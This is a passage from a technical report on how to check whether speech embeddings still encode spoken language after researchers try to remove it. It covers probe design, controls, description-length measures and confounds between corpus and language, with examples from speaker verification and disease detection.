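# Testing whether speech embeddings still encode language after an attempt to remove it

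## Why researchers try to remove language from speech embeddings

A speech embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a recording. Systems that recognise speakers or screen for illness work on these vectors instead of the sound. The vector usually also encodes which language was spoken, even if nobody trained the network to recognise languages. When this causes problems, researchers edit the embeddings to remove language information, then train a small classifier to test whether it can still predict the language from the edited embeddings.

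### From a recording to one vector

Most of the embeddings discussed here come from self-supervised speech models, networks that learn from audio without transcripts or other labels. In the usual training task, which Pasad (2025) describes in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, the network predicts hidden stretches of a recording from the sound on either side. HuBERT and WavLM, two widely used models, learned this way from English speech alone. A third, XLS-R, learned from 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages.

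In such a model, convolutional layers first turn each short slice of the waveform (a frame) into a vector. Transformer layers then revise each frame's vector using the other frames. In *Recreating Neural Activity During Speech Production with Language and Speech Model Embeddings* (2025), a two-second clip run through XLS-R produces 99 frames of 1,024 numbers each at each of 24 layers, or about 100,000 numbers per layer. Longer clips produce more.

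Pooling reduces the frames to a single vector whose size does not depend on the length of the clip. The commonest form is a plain average, which Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, write as

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\mathbf{h}^{(l)}_f$$

where $\mathbf{h}^{(l)}_f$ is the vector for frame $f$ at layer $l$ and $F$ is the number of frames. The result is the embedding. Averaging discards the order of the frames but keeps a trace of which sounds occurred and how often, and languages differ in exactly that. Each layer also yields its own embedding, so a finding about language in "HuBERT embeddings" really concerns one layer and one way of pooling.

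### Reading language from an embedding, and editing it out

Language identification means naming the language spoken in a recording. To build a system for this, engineers usually put a classifier on top of a speech model and train the two together. The system in *Neighbors and relatives* (2025), a study of how embeddings reflect relationships among languages, pools the frame vectors of XLS-R and adds a classification head. The system was trained on 6,600 hours of YouTube speech in 107 languages.

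A probe looks similar but serves a different purpose. Researchers train this small classifier on fixed embeddings to find out what the embeddings contain. In *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a model $f$ turns an input $x$ into a representation $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$, and a separate classifier $g$ learns to map that representation to a property $z$, which in this report is the language. Only $g$ changes during training, so any information $g$ uses must already have been in the representation.

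The simplest probe is linear. It computes a score for each language $j$,

$$s_j = \mathbf{w}_j^\top \mathbf{h} + b_j,$$

and picks the highest. For three languages and an embedding of 1,024 numbers it has 3,075 adjustable values, far fewer than the speech model underneath. *Adapting Where It Matters* (2026) has a typical example, built on the speech recogniser Whisper: freeze the recogniser, average its hidden vectors over time, train a single linear layer to predict the language, and report accuracy on a separate test set.

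An intervention deliberately changes an embedding before anything else uses it, whereas a probe leaves the embedding unchanged. One simple intervention subtracts the average Spanish embedding from the embedding of each Spanish recording and adds the average German one. Another finds the directions along which languages differ and deletes the part of each embedding that lies along them. A removal method is an intervention, or a change to the model's training, intended to remove information about language from the embeddings.

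### Recognising one speaker in two languages

Speaker verification systems decide whether two recordings come from the same person, typically by measuring how closely the recordings' embeddings point in the same direction (their cosine similarity). A bilingual speaker who switches languages should still match, but in practice the match is weaker than when both recordings are in the same language.

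*LASE* (Menta, 2026) measured how much changing language alters a voice's embedding, using eight synthetic voices speaking English, Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. With a WavLM-based speaker model, the median similarity between two clips of the same voice was 0.927 within a language and 0.845 across languages. Clips of different voices scored 0.600, so changing language lowered similarity about a quarter as much as changing voice did. The corpus excluded clips whose similarity to the voice's first English sample was below 0.90, which probably makes the measured drop across languages too small. For a second set of voices, with Indian accents, that drop was only 0.006, so its size depends heavily on who is speaking.

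Most benchmarks use different people in each language, which mixes up the effect of language with the effect of the speaker. To separate them, Buitrago and Hernando (2026), in *Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages*, collected natural recordings of bilinguals who speak Spanish and one other Iberian language. Using the same speakers in both languages made the behaviour of Spanish and the other language more similar for Catalan, Galician and Portuguese, but not for Basque. They conclude that language mismatch remains the main cause of the drop in performance.

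They also computed how far each person's average embedding moved between languages, and whether different people's embeddings moved in the same direction. The movements had an average cosine of 0.42 with one another for Spanish and Portuguese, and 0.03 for Spanish and Galician. The shared direction is more informative than the distance, because some movement would appear between any two batches of one person's recordings. A removal method that applies the same correction to everybody could therefore remove some of the shift between Spanish and Portuguese, but very little of the shift between Spanish and Galician.

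Language information in speech embeddings can raise error rates in speaker verification. In *Simple Language Normalization Wins*, Hosseini-Kivanani (2026) tested a verification system on 40 languages. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common, was 0.75% in the easiest combination of languages and 5.18% in the hardest, where the true speaker changes language and the impostors do not. Deleting 30 language-related directions from the 256-number embeddings lowered the overall rate from 2.70% to 2.18%, but those directions came from the same development speakers as the test trials. On held-out speakers, the rate also fell by about half a percentage point, from 8.92% to 8.40%, but this was a relative reduction of only about 6%, compared with 19% on the development speakers.

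Training a speaker model to remove language from its embeddings can also improve speaker verification, though sometimes only slightly. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge*, penalised their model whenever a classifier could identify the language from its embeddings, and the error rate on development data fell from 0.950% to 0.937%.

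### Detecting disease in a language with no patients

The second use can fail more dangerously. Recordings of patients are scarce, and for many languages a research team can obtain speech only from healthy volunteers. Suppose a team trains a detector on patients and healthy speakers in Czech and German, and adds healthy speakers in Spanish, the language in which it hopes to use the detector. Every Spanish recording in the training set is labeled "healthy", so the detector can classify all of them correctly by learning that Spanish means healthy, without using symptoms. It is then liable to label Spanish-speaking patients healthy too.

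Language is then a confound. It is associated with both the inputs and the label, so a classifier can use it in place of the intended signal. Measuring accuracy on more data of the same kind would not expose the problem, because the shortcut works there too. The problem would appear only with patients who speak the new language, and the data doesn't include them.

Leaving out the healthy Spanish speakers removes the shortcut, but the detector must then classify speakers of a language absent from its training data. Pattanayak and colleagues trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier) on English interviews to detect depression and applied it to Mandarin. It classified all ten speakers in the test set as healthy, although five had depression. Ten people are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but the result shows why researchers would like an embedding that is unaffected by language.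 The two corpora also differ in the speakers' ages, the recording conditions and the form of the interview, so what researchers attribute to language may partly come from differences such as the microphone.

### The usual inference

Reports of successful removal tend to follow the same argument. A probe predicts language well from the original embeddings. After the researchers edit the embeddings, the probe's score falls to chance, the score of a predictor that ignores the embedding, and they conclude that language is gone. For example, in *Adapting Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Dysarthria Detection in Parkinson's Disease*, a study of speech in three languages, Hernandez, Yeo and colleagues (March 2026) reported that the probe's score fell from 96% to about a third and concluded that their edit had effectively removed language-dependent structure.

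Menta makes much the same argument about a network trained to hide language, concluding that the embedding holds no usable language information because the language classifier never beat random guessing. But that classifier was the one the network was trained to fool, not a new probe trained on the finished embeddings. Similar reasoning appeared earlier in research on text models. Belinkov's review cites influential work that treated low probe accuracy as a sign that a property was absent, and one early paper that immediately softened this claim to "not encoded in a useful way".

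The two possible outcomes of a probe do not carry equal weight. If a probe names the language of new recordings well above chance, and the data contain no other cue to it, the information is there. If the probe fails, the information may be gone, or it may sit somewhere that this probe does not reach. "Language is gone" can therefore mean any of four things:

1. This probe fails on the edited embeddings.
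2. No linear probe succeeds on them.
3. No classifier of any kind succeeds on them.
4. The downstream system, such as the disease detector, no longer relies on language.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026), a study of text models, explicitly draws most of these distinctions. It separates three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a fixed probe fails, that no linear probe can recover the information, and that the model's behavior has changed.

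### What evidence each claim needs

When one probe fails, that can be very weak evidence that language has been removed from an embedding. For example, an embedding might consist of two numbers, both close to +1 for German recordings and close to −1 for Spanish ones. A probe that relies on the first number identifies the language perfectly. If the first number is then set to zero for every recording, that probe does no better than chance, but a new probe that reads the second number is right every time.

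Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, so they can encode the same information more than once, and something like this does happen. Punglia and colleagues removed ten language-related directions from the internal vectors of four text models handling eleven languages. In three of the models, the original probe's accuracy fell to between 24% and 36%. New probes trained on the edited vectors stayed above 99.7%.

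To claim that no linear probe can identify the language, a researcher has to either train new probes on the edited embeddings and test them on unseen recordings, or prove that the edit prevents it. Existing proofs rely on giving every language the same mean embedding, a condition known as linear guardedness.

Even a proof of that kind doesn't rule out that other classifiers can identify the language. Suppose the two numbers have the same sign in German recordings and opposite signs in Spanish ones, with all the combinations equally common. Both numbers then average to zero in each language, and a linear probe trained in the usual way learns to make the same guess every time. But a rule that multiplies the two numbers can always identify the language, because the product is positive for German and negative for Spanish.

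Linear probes miss some of the information in speech embeddings. *S-JEPA* (2026), which introduces a speech model of that name, compares linear probes with small neural networks at recognising phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. The networks outperformed the linear probes by 5.2 percentage points on S-JEPA's embeddings, 1.4 on WavLM's and 1.7 on HuBERT's. These figures are only for phonemes, so how much information about language linear probes miss would have to be measured separately.

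The claim that no classifier of any kind can identify the language is the hardest to support. It means that embeddings follow the same distribution in every language, which no list of failed classifiers can prove. A longer and more varied list makes the claim more believable, because different classifiers miss different things. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), which works with text, a four-layer network trained on one set of edited embeddings recovered the supposedly erased property 52.9% of the time, compared with 50.1% for always guessing the more common class. A classifier that looked up the most similar examples reached 57.3% on the same embeddings, so testing only the network would have made the removal look more complete.

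A language probe alone cannot show whether the downstream system relies on language, because the system may not use all the information in an embedding. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers removed grammatical properties from a text model's representations. Properties that probes had detected easily often mattered little to the model's predictions. A disease detector might likewise not use language information that a probe can detect. Conversely, if no classifier could recover language from the embeddings, a detector that receives only the embedding cannot use it, at least across all recordings taken together. Among patients alone, the embeddings may still differ by language.

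The direct evidence comes from running the system. For speaker verification, researchers compare errors when the true speaker changes language with errors when the speaker does not. Hosseini-Kivanani made this comparison after deleting the language directions. Errors fell in all four combinations of languages, but a gap remained between the easiest and the hardest. For disease detection, researchers test on patients who speak the target language, so a team that has no such recordings for training still has to find some for the test.

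## Training a probe for language

Researchers first train a probe on unedited embeddings and use its score as the baseline for measuring any later drop. If they train the probe badly, the baseline is too low, and even a useless edit can appear to have worked. If the probe relies on something other than language, such as who is speaking, the baseline is too high and a later drop is hard to interpret.

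### Choosing the layer and the pooling

The probe should be trained on embeddings from the layer that the downstream system will use. If that layer hasn't been chosen, every layer is worth probing, because results can differ greatly between them. *Anuvani-LID* (2026), which introduces a language identification system for Indian languages, reports linear probes on each block of a pretrained speech encoder. Macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 defined below, peaked at about 0.56 in blocks 9 to 11 and dropped to 0.13 at block 17, so anyone who had probed only block 17 would have concluded that the encoder hardly encodes language. Fine-tuning on 54,600 hours of speech raised the peak to 0.86, at block 12.

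Reporting only the best of many layers slightly overstates the result, because chance partly determines which layer scores highest. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 49 sets of hidden states from Gemma-4-12B, a language model that takes in audio directly. For each best layer, they also reported the range of neighbouring layers that scored at least 95% as high. The best layer for the speaker's gender was 8, but the range ran from layer 1 to layer 33, so the exact peak means little.

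A plain average over frames is a sensible default for pooling. Abdullah, Shaik and Klakow (2024), in *Wave to Interlingua*, compared it with using only the frame at the centre of the recording. A logistic regression on XLS-R embeddings identified the language correctly 60.5% of the time from the average and 23.4% from the central frame. With a version of XLS-R fine-tuned for speech translation, the figures were 88.6% and 83.4%. Fine-tuning had evidently spread information about the language into individual frames, whereas with the original model a probe has to collect it from the whole recording. If the downstream system pools differently, the probe should match it.

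### Standardising and splitting

Some of the numbers in an embedding vary much more than others. Standardising puts them on one scale by replacing each number $h_k$ with

$$\tilde h_k = \frac{h_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its mean and standard deviation over the training recordings. This matters because the classifier described below penalises large weights, and without standardising it would penalise the use of low-variance numbers most heavily. The test recordings must play no part in computing $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$, or the test would no longer be on unseen data. With cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, this means computing them afresh every time, as Rahul and colleagues did.

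All recordings of one person should go on the same side of the train-test split. Most people in a multilingual corpus speak only one language in it, so a probe could identify the speaker and predict the language paired with that speaker in training. At layer 6 of Gemma-4-12B, a linear probe identified the speaker from a known set 99.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. Rahul and colleagues therefore kept speakers apart when probing for every property except speaker identity, while balancing the classes across five folds. They also used the same folds at every layer, so that differences in score came from the embeddings and not from how the recordings were divided. The same folds should also be used before and after the attempt to remove language.

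Some corpora don't record who is speaking. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (2026), a study of speech recognisers, uses random splits for such corpora and notes that they may inflate accuracy in the early layers. If a paper on language removal doesn't mention speakers when it describes its split, the probe's score before removal may be too high.

If each language comes from its own corpus, a probe can identify the language from the microphones and rooms that the training and test sets share, even if their speakers differ. Embeddings retain information about recording conditions. In *Beyond Transcription* (2025), a probe on Whisper's encoder distinguished noisy from clean speech with 90.0% accuracy.

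### The classifiers

Regularised logistic regression is the usual first choice. It turns the score $s_j$ of each language into a probability and looks for the weights that minimise a loss:

$$p(j\mid\mathbf h)=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},\qquad \mathcal L=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid\mathbf h_i)+\lambda\sum_j\lVert\mathbf w_j\rVert^2 .$$

The first term of the loss is small when the probe gives high probability to the true language $y_i$ of each recording. The second term penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A small corpus needs this penalty because a linear classifier with 1,024 inputs can fit any assignment of two labels to as many as 1,025 recordings, provided their embeddings are affinely independent. Perfect training accuracy on such a corpus is therefore not evidence that the embeddings encode language. Researchers choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation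 within the training set, again with no speaker in more than one fold.

Reducing the embedding's dimensions before training the probe can also limit overfitting. Kahali, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingual Medical ASR Adaptation Through Layer-Wise Analysis*, had only 100 to 138 recordings per task and kept the 50 directions along which the embeddings varied most. This is reasonable for describing a model but risky for testing a removal method, because it could discard a low-variance direction that still encodes language.

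Logistic regression's loss has a single minimum, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point, and a failure is direct evidence that no linear probe succeeds. A small multilayer network can also learn rules that logistic regression can't, namely those that depend on how two numbers in the embedding combine, such as whether they have the same sign. With one hidden layer, the network computes $W_2\,g(W_1\mathbf h)$, where $g$ replaces negative values with zero.

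The two classifiers need separate scores. Kahali and colleagues averaged the results of a logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a small network. After a removal, such an average could hide the most important case, where the linear probes fail to identify the language but the network succeeds.

### The score

Plain accuracy is misleading when some languages are more common than others. Suppose 80% of the test recordings are English, 10% German and 10% Spanish. A predictor that always answers "English" has an accuracy of 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each language. Here those are 100% for English and 0% for German and Spanish, so the balanced accuracy is 33.3%.

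Macro-F1 also counts each language equally, but takes account of false alarms. For one language,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $R$ is the share of that language's recordings that the probe finds and $P$ is the share of its answers naming that language that are correct. Macro-F1 is the average over languages. The predictor that always says "English" gets 0.89 for English and 0 for the other two, which makes 0.30. Balanced accuracy has the convenience that a constant guess always scores one divided by the number of languages. With macro-F1, researchers have to compute that baseline from the class sizes.

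An average across languages can hide one that is still easy to identify. *Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection* (2026) gives a probe's hit rate for each language, and a report on removing language information should too.

Cross-entropy, the first term of the loss above, measures how confident the probe is in the right language, which both scores leave out. In base-2 logarithms, a probe that always gives the right language a probability of 0.99 has a cross-entropy of 0.01 bits per recording. One that always gives it 0.40 and the other two languages 0.30 each has a cross-entropy of 1.32 bits. Both probes are right every time, but the second is only slightly better by this measure than a uniform guess among three languages, which has a cross-entropy of 1.58 bits. A badly calibrated probe can have a higher cross-entropy than a uniform guess while still being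 right more often than chance, so cross-entropy should be reported with the other scores and cannot replace them.

### Controls

The simplest control is to always guess the most common label and score that guess on the same folds as the probe. Another is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. Shuffling removes any real relation between the embeddings and the labels, so the probe should do no better than guessing. A higher score suggests a leak between training and test data. Rahul and colleagues ran this control at every layer. For 57 speech sounds, shuffled labels gave a macro-F1 of about 0.015, compared with 0.65 for real labels at the best layer.

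Shuffling the language labels recording by recording also breaks the link between speakers and languages, so it won't reveal a split that puts the same speaker in both the training and test sets. Shuffling by speaker is better because all of one person's recordings then receive the same shuffled label. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies the same idea to networks trained on formal tasks such as parity, swapping labels between whole sequences and repeating this ten times. Repetition is especially important with few speakers, since a single shuffle can leave many of them with their true language.

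An untrained network, with the same design as the speech model but random weights, shows how much of the probe's score does not depend on training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested probes that labelled words by part of speech on ELMo, a text model. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. Such a small gap is a problem for a study of what models learn, but it matters less for a removal test, because a disease detector can use language information that passes through random weights just as easily as information the model learned to represent.

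Hewitt and Liang also devised control tasks, which test whether a probe merely memorises labels. They gave each distinct word a random part of speech, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurred. These labels follow no linguistic rule, so a probe has to learn them word by word.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random ones | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
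| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained almost nothing on the real task but was far better at memorising. Dropout, a popular remedy that switches off random units during training, did not help. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" to mean the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy at memorising, while researchers who study removal use it to mean how far an edit spares everything other than its target.

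The control task for language assigns a random language to each speaker, instead of a random label to each word, and tests the probe on new recordings of the same speakers. Testing on different speakers would make the task impossible, because their voices have no connection to their randomly assigned languages. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of text models, pairs a control of this kind with one that shuffles the true labels within each group. In speech, the groups could be corpora that each contain several languages. Comparing the probe's accuracy on true and shuffled labels would then show whether it can separate languages within a corpus.

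A high control score can come from the representation rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.5% on a control task, even though other tests suggested that it did little learning. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot help with random labels. This objection is stronger for speech, because embeddings identify speakers so well that even a simple probe can easily learn labels tied to speakers.

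Control tasks also matter less in a removal test than in the research they were designed for. Hewitt and Liang used them to check whether a probe's success came from the representation or from the probe itself. If a probe correctly identifies the language of speakers who were not in its training data, it cannot have succeeded by memorising speakers. A removal test should include some powerful probes, because a weak one may miss language information that remains.

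### Measuring how easily a probe extracts language

A probe can reach the same final accuracy on two kinds of embeddings even if it needs ten training recordings for one and a thousand for the other. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that distinguishes these cases. The measure is the smallest number of bits needed to send the language labels to someone who already has the embeddings. The better the embeddings predict the labels, the fewer bits are needed.

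In the version that is easiest to run, the online code, they divide the data into blocks. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without any help from the embeddings, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ languages. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next one, where a label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. The total is

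$$L=t_1\log_2 K+\sum_{b=2}^{S}\;\sum_{n\in B_b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_n\mid\mathbf h_n)},$$

where $B_b$ is the $b$-th of the $S$ blocks and $q_{b-1}$ is the probability given by the probe after training on all the blocks before it. A probe that learns quickly saves bits from early on. For 1,200 recordings in three languages, sending the labels without the embeddings takes 1,902 bits. An embedding that makes language obvious might bring that down to 200, and one that hides it better to 900, even if both probes end at 99% accuracy.

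Voita and Titov's other version, the variational code, directly includes the probe's complexity in the code length and needs a special training method. The two versions agreed closely in their experiments. On the lowest layer of ELMo, a network scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random ones. The online code needed 173,000 bits for the real labels and 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy wrongly ranked the random task above the real one eight times, while code length ranked them correctly every time.

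If an edit lengthened the code but left the probe's accuracy unchanged, language would still be present but harder to extract. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) used the online code to evaluate removal in text. For speech, each block should contain only speakers who are absent from the earlier blocks, or the probe will benefit from recognising them. Voita and Titov's first block held 0.1% of their data, which would be about one recording in a corpus of 1,200, so small corpora need larger blocks and results averaged over several orderings of the data.

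### What probes find before any removal

An early study shows how much a language probe's results depend on the speech model's training data. In *Probing phoneme, language and speaker information in unsupervised speech representations*, de Seyssel, Lavechin and colleagues (2022) trained three models on 3,200 hours of speech each, one on English audiobooks, one on French and one on both. The models used contrastive predictive coding, in which a network learns to pick the true continuation of a recording from a set of decoys. The researchers tested them on 20 hours of other English and French speech, balanced by language and gender. They averaged the frames of each speech sound, so a probe had to identify the language from a fraction of a second of audio.

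They then repeated the test with a penalty on the absolute size of the probe's weights. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the probe relies on few of the embedding's 256 values. The table gives the error rates, with the number of values used in brackets. Guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

| Model's training speech | No penalty | Moderate penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
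| English | 21.7% (256) | 27.7% (53) | 49.4% (0) |
| French | 20.8% (256) | 26.6% (45) | 39.7% (1) |
| English and French | 8.2% (256) | 12.0% (22) | 13.2% (1) |

With the bilingual model's embeddings, a probe could identify the language with 86.8% accuracy from a single number. In the monolingual models, the information was weaker and spread over many numbers. A two-dimensional plot of the monolingual embeddings showed no separation between the languages, yet a probe identified the language almost four times out of five, so overlap in such a plot is poor evidence that language has been removed. Deleting the single number from the bilingual embeddings might not remove language either, because the penalty makes a probe choose among numbers that carry the same information. The paper does not report whether its 85/15 data split kept speakers apart, so some of the accuracy could come from recognizing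 voices heard in training.

Abdullah and colleagues asked whether a speech translation model represents all languages alike. Their model, the fine-tuned XLS-R already mentioned, translates 21 languages into English. The source language became much easier to identify after fine-tuning, although one might expect a translation model to discard it. The probe did best in the middle layers of the original XLS-R, but in the last layer of the translation model, where its accuracy was 88.6%. Guessing among 21 equally common languages would give about 5%. The translation model also brought sentences with the same meaning closer together across languages, so embeddings can encode meaning similarly across languages and still encode the source language.

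Whisper has an encoder that processes the audio and a decoder that writes the text. Kahali and colleagues trained a probe on the encoder of Whisper-Small, and it separated English from German medical speech with a macro-F1 of at least 0.990 from the first layer onwards. They warn that the two languages came from different corpora. The German recordings were of an operating physician in one hospital, so the probe may partly have identified a voice and a room. After fine-tuning on both languages, the average English and average German embeddings pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98 or more at every layer. The probe still told the languages apart almost perfectly, so near-parallel averages don't show that language has been removed.

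In the decoder of a larger Whisper model, *Adapting Where It Matters* reports accuracy near 100% for five languages in the early and late layers and about 93% around layer 17 of 32. Guessing among five equally common languages would give only 20%, so the paper's description of the middle layers as language-agnostic is hard to accept. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026), which examines a text model, describes such dips better. It says that layers differ in how strongly they express language, and that sorting them into layers with and without it is misleading.

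### How much of the embedding language accounts for

*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), a study of speech recognisers, treats a probe's macro-F1 only as a measure of how accessible a property is to a linear classifier. A probe's score does not measure how much of an embedding encodes language.

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an embedding a property accounts for. They used an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction and predicts the embedding from known facts about the speech, including its acoustics, speech sounds, words and speaker identity. They fitted a regularised linear regression and measured the unexplained variance, the share of the embedding's variation that the prediction misses. They then left out one group of facts, refitted the regression, and measured how much the unexplained variance rose. The rise is what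 that group contributes beyond all the others.

The two kinds of probe can give different results. In wav2vec 2.0, another self-supervised speech model, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. In the other kind of probe, leaving out the speaker raised the unexplained variance less than leaving out the speech sounds did. In the top layers of a version fine-tuned to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds well above the baseline, although speech sounds explained almost none of the variance.

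Shen and colleagues did not include language in their regression, and adding it would take care. If every speaker uses only one language, speaker identity already determines the language, so leaving language out would appear to make no difference. The data would need to include bilingual speakers, or the regression would have to omit speaker identity and attribute differences between people to language. A property's measured contribution also depends on how many numbers describe it. When Shen and colleagues cut their description of words from 100 numbers to 25, its measured contribution fell to about 57% of what it had been.

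With language as the only predictor, the calculation is simple. The share of variance it explains is

$$R^2=\frac{\sum_j n_j\lVert\boldsymbol\mu_j-\boldsymbol\mu\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert\mathbf h_i-\boldsymbol\mu\rVert^2},$$

where $\boldsymbol\mu_j$ is the mean embedding of language $j$, $n_j$ the number of its recordings and $\boldsymbol\mu$ the overall mean. Take an embedding of 1,024 independent, normally distributed numbers, each with a variance of 1 within a language. Let one of them average +3 in German and −3 in Spanish, with the two languages equally common, and let the others have the same average in both. Language then explains 9 parts in 1,033 of the variance, less than 1%, and a linear probe can still name it correctly 99.9% of the time.

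## Checking that the probe detects language and not the corpus

When each language comes from its own corpus, a language probe with near-perfect accuracy may have learned to distinguish the corpora rather than the languages. Dey et al. (2022) warn in *An Overview of Indian Spoken Language Recognition from Machine Learning Perspective* that a classifier can mistake differences between recording environments for differences between languages.

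### One corpus per language

A simple model shows the difficulty. Suppose an embedding is the sum of a part that depends on the language, $\mathbf a$, a part that depends on the corpus, $\mathbf b$, and random variation. If all the German recordings come from one corpus and all the Spanish ones from another, the average embeddings differ by

$$\boldsymbol\mu_G-\boldsymbol\mu_S=(\mathbf a_G-\mathbf a_S)+(\mathbf b_G-\mathbf b_S).$$

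The data determine only the sum of the language and corpus effects. Any division of that sum between the two fits equally well, and more recordings from the same two corpora don't help separate them.

A removal method fitted to these data removes the same unknown mixture of language and corpus effects. For example, if German adds 1 to one number in the embedding and the German corpus adds 1.5, while Spanish and its corpus subtract the same amounts, the averages for the two languages are +2.5 and −2.5. Subtracting each language's average makes both zero, and a linear probe's accuracy falls to chance.

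Suppose a German speaker uses the Spanish team's equipment. Before the edit, the number is −0.5 for this speaker and −2.5 for a Spanish speaker in the same room, a gap of 2. After the edit, the number is −3 for the German speaker and 0 for the Spanish speaker, a gap of 3. The edit has made the languages easier to tell apart in that room, even though the probe's accuracy on the original data fell to chance.

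### Identifying the corpus within one language

A quick check is to train a probe to distinguish two corpora in the same language. If this probe succeeds, the language probe could have relied on differences between corpora, although this doesn't prove that it did.

Kahali and colleagues' near-perfect probe for English and German medical speech compared two corpora. They also ran a probe within English, which separated medical phrases from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook readings, with a macro-F1 of at least 0.984 at every layer. The language probe scored hardly higher. The English-only probe can't have relied on language, but it could have relied on subject matter, sound or both, since the English corpora differ in both.

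Speech embeddings can differ by corpus even when the recordings are clean. In *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans*, Elbanna (2023) computed HuBERT embeddings for 15,089 three-second clips from three fairly clean English corpora, after equalising the clips' loudness and sampling rate. The 599 speakers still clustered largely by corpus, which Elbanna tentatively attributes to the microphones. Measured by distance, the clustering was clear for two of the corpora and weaker for LibriSpeech.

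Noise reduction may not help either. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) used recordings of English speakers who stutter, some from a clinic and some from University College London. A classifier identified the recording site from wav2vec 2.0 embeddings of new speakers with an F1 of 0.85, and its score was the same after software removed background noise from the recordings.

### How much recording conditions matter

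In *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?*, Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues (2026) examined how well Parkinson's disease detectors perform on unfamiliar data. They trained logistic regressions on embeddings from nine speech models and, for comparison, on 88 handcrafted acoustic measurements. Their main corpora, one each in German, Spanish and Czech, came from the team of Hernandez and colleagues. That team's claim to have removed language is therefore open to the same doubt, because apparent differences between languages may be differences between corpora.

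The reference score was balanced accuracy on new speakers from the training corpus. Five scenarios then moved the test data further and further from the training data:

1. The same test speakers, but their second take of each task. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on average.
2. The same language and tasks, but different recording conditions. The team trained on clean Spanish recordings and tested on noisy ones, or the reverse, and accuracy fell by 12.5 points.
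3. A different corpus in a different language, where the fall was 16.3 points.
4. A second group of German speakers, who performed other tasks and included people with dementia.
5. The same second group, but with detectors trained on Spanish or Czech.

The second scenario suggests that recording conditions could account for much of the loss in the third, which a team that had run only the third might have blamed entirely on language. But we can't simply subtract one figure from the other. The noisy Spanish set came from 40 other people, so differences between the groups of patients may have contributed, and it lacked the sustained vowels included in the third scenario. The average loss of 12.5 points also includes the handcrafted measurements, which lost 32.4. The nine speech models alone lost about 10 points on average.

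The size of the drop also depended on the direction of the test. For read speech, detectors trained on clean recordings lost 16.3 points on noisy ones, while those trained on noisy recordings lost only 6.6 on clean ones. A check for corpus effects should therefore test both directions.

The best layer for detecting disease also depended on the corpus. On a task where people repeat syllables quickly, the large version of WavLM did best at layer 24 in German, layer 1 in Spanish and layer 22 in Czech. Some of these peaks may mean little, since accuracy on read Spanish hardly changed from layer to layer. But if the best layer varies this much between corpora, a study with one corpus per language can't assume that its layer-by-layer results reflect the language rather than the corpus.

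In the last two scenarios, only nine of 540 combinations of model, task and training corpus separated Parkinson's patients from healthy speakers even moderately well. All nine also gave people with dementia similarly high probabilities of having Parkinson's. With 540 combinations tested, these nine could easily have done well by chance. At best, they seem to have learned a general difference between patients and healthy people.

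### Why a probe uses the corpus even when it doesn't need to

A probe trained to detect language can rely on information about the corpus even when the embedding also contains perfectly good information about language. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen. The paper is about text models, but its proof applies to any fixed vectors that meet its conditions.

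They consider a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. That distance is the margin. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution if a linear boundary can separate the training data perfectly and training continues indefinitely. In terms of language and corpus, the lemma makes three assumptions:

1. The embedding is fixed and divides neatly into language features $\mathbf z_p$ and other features $\mathbf z_m$, such as those that reflect the microphone.
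2. The language features alone allow a linear probe to separate the languages perfectly.
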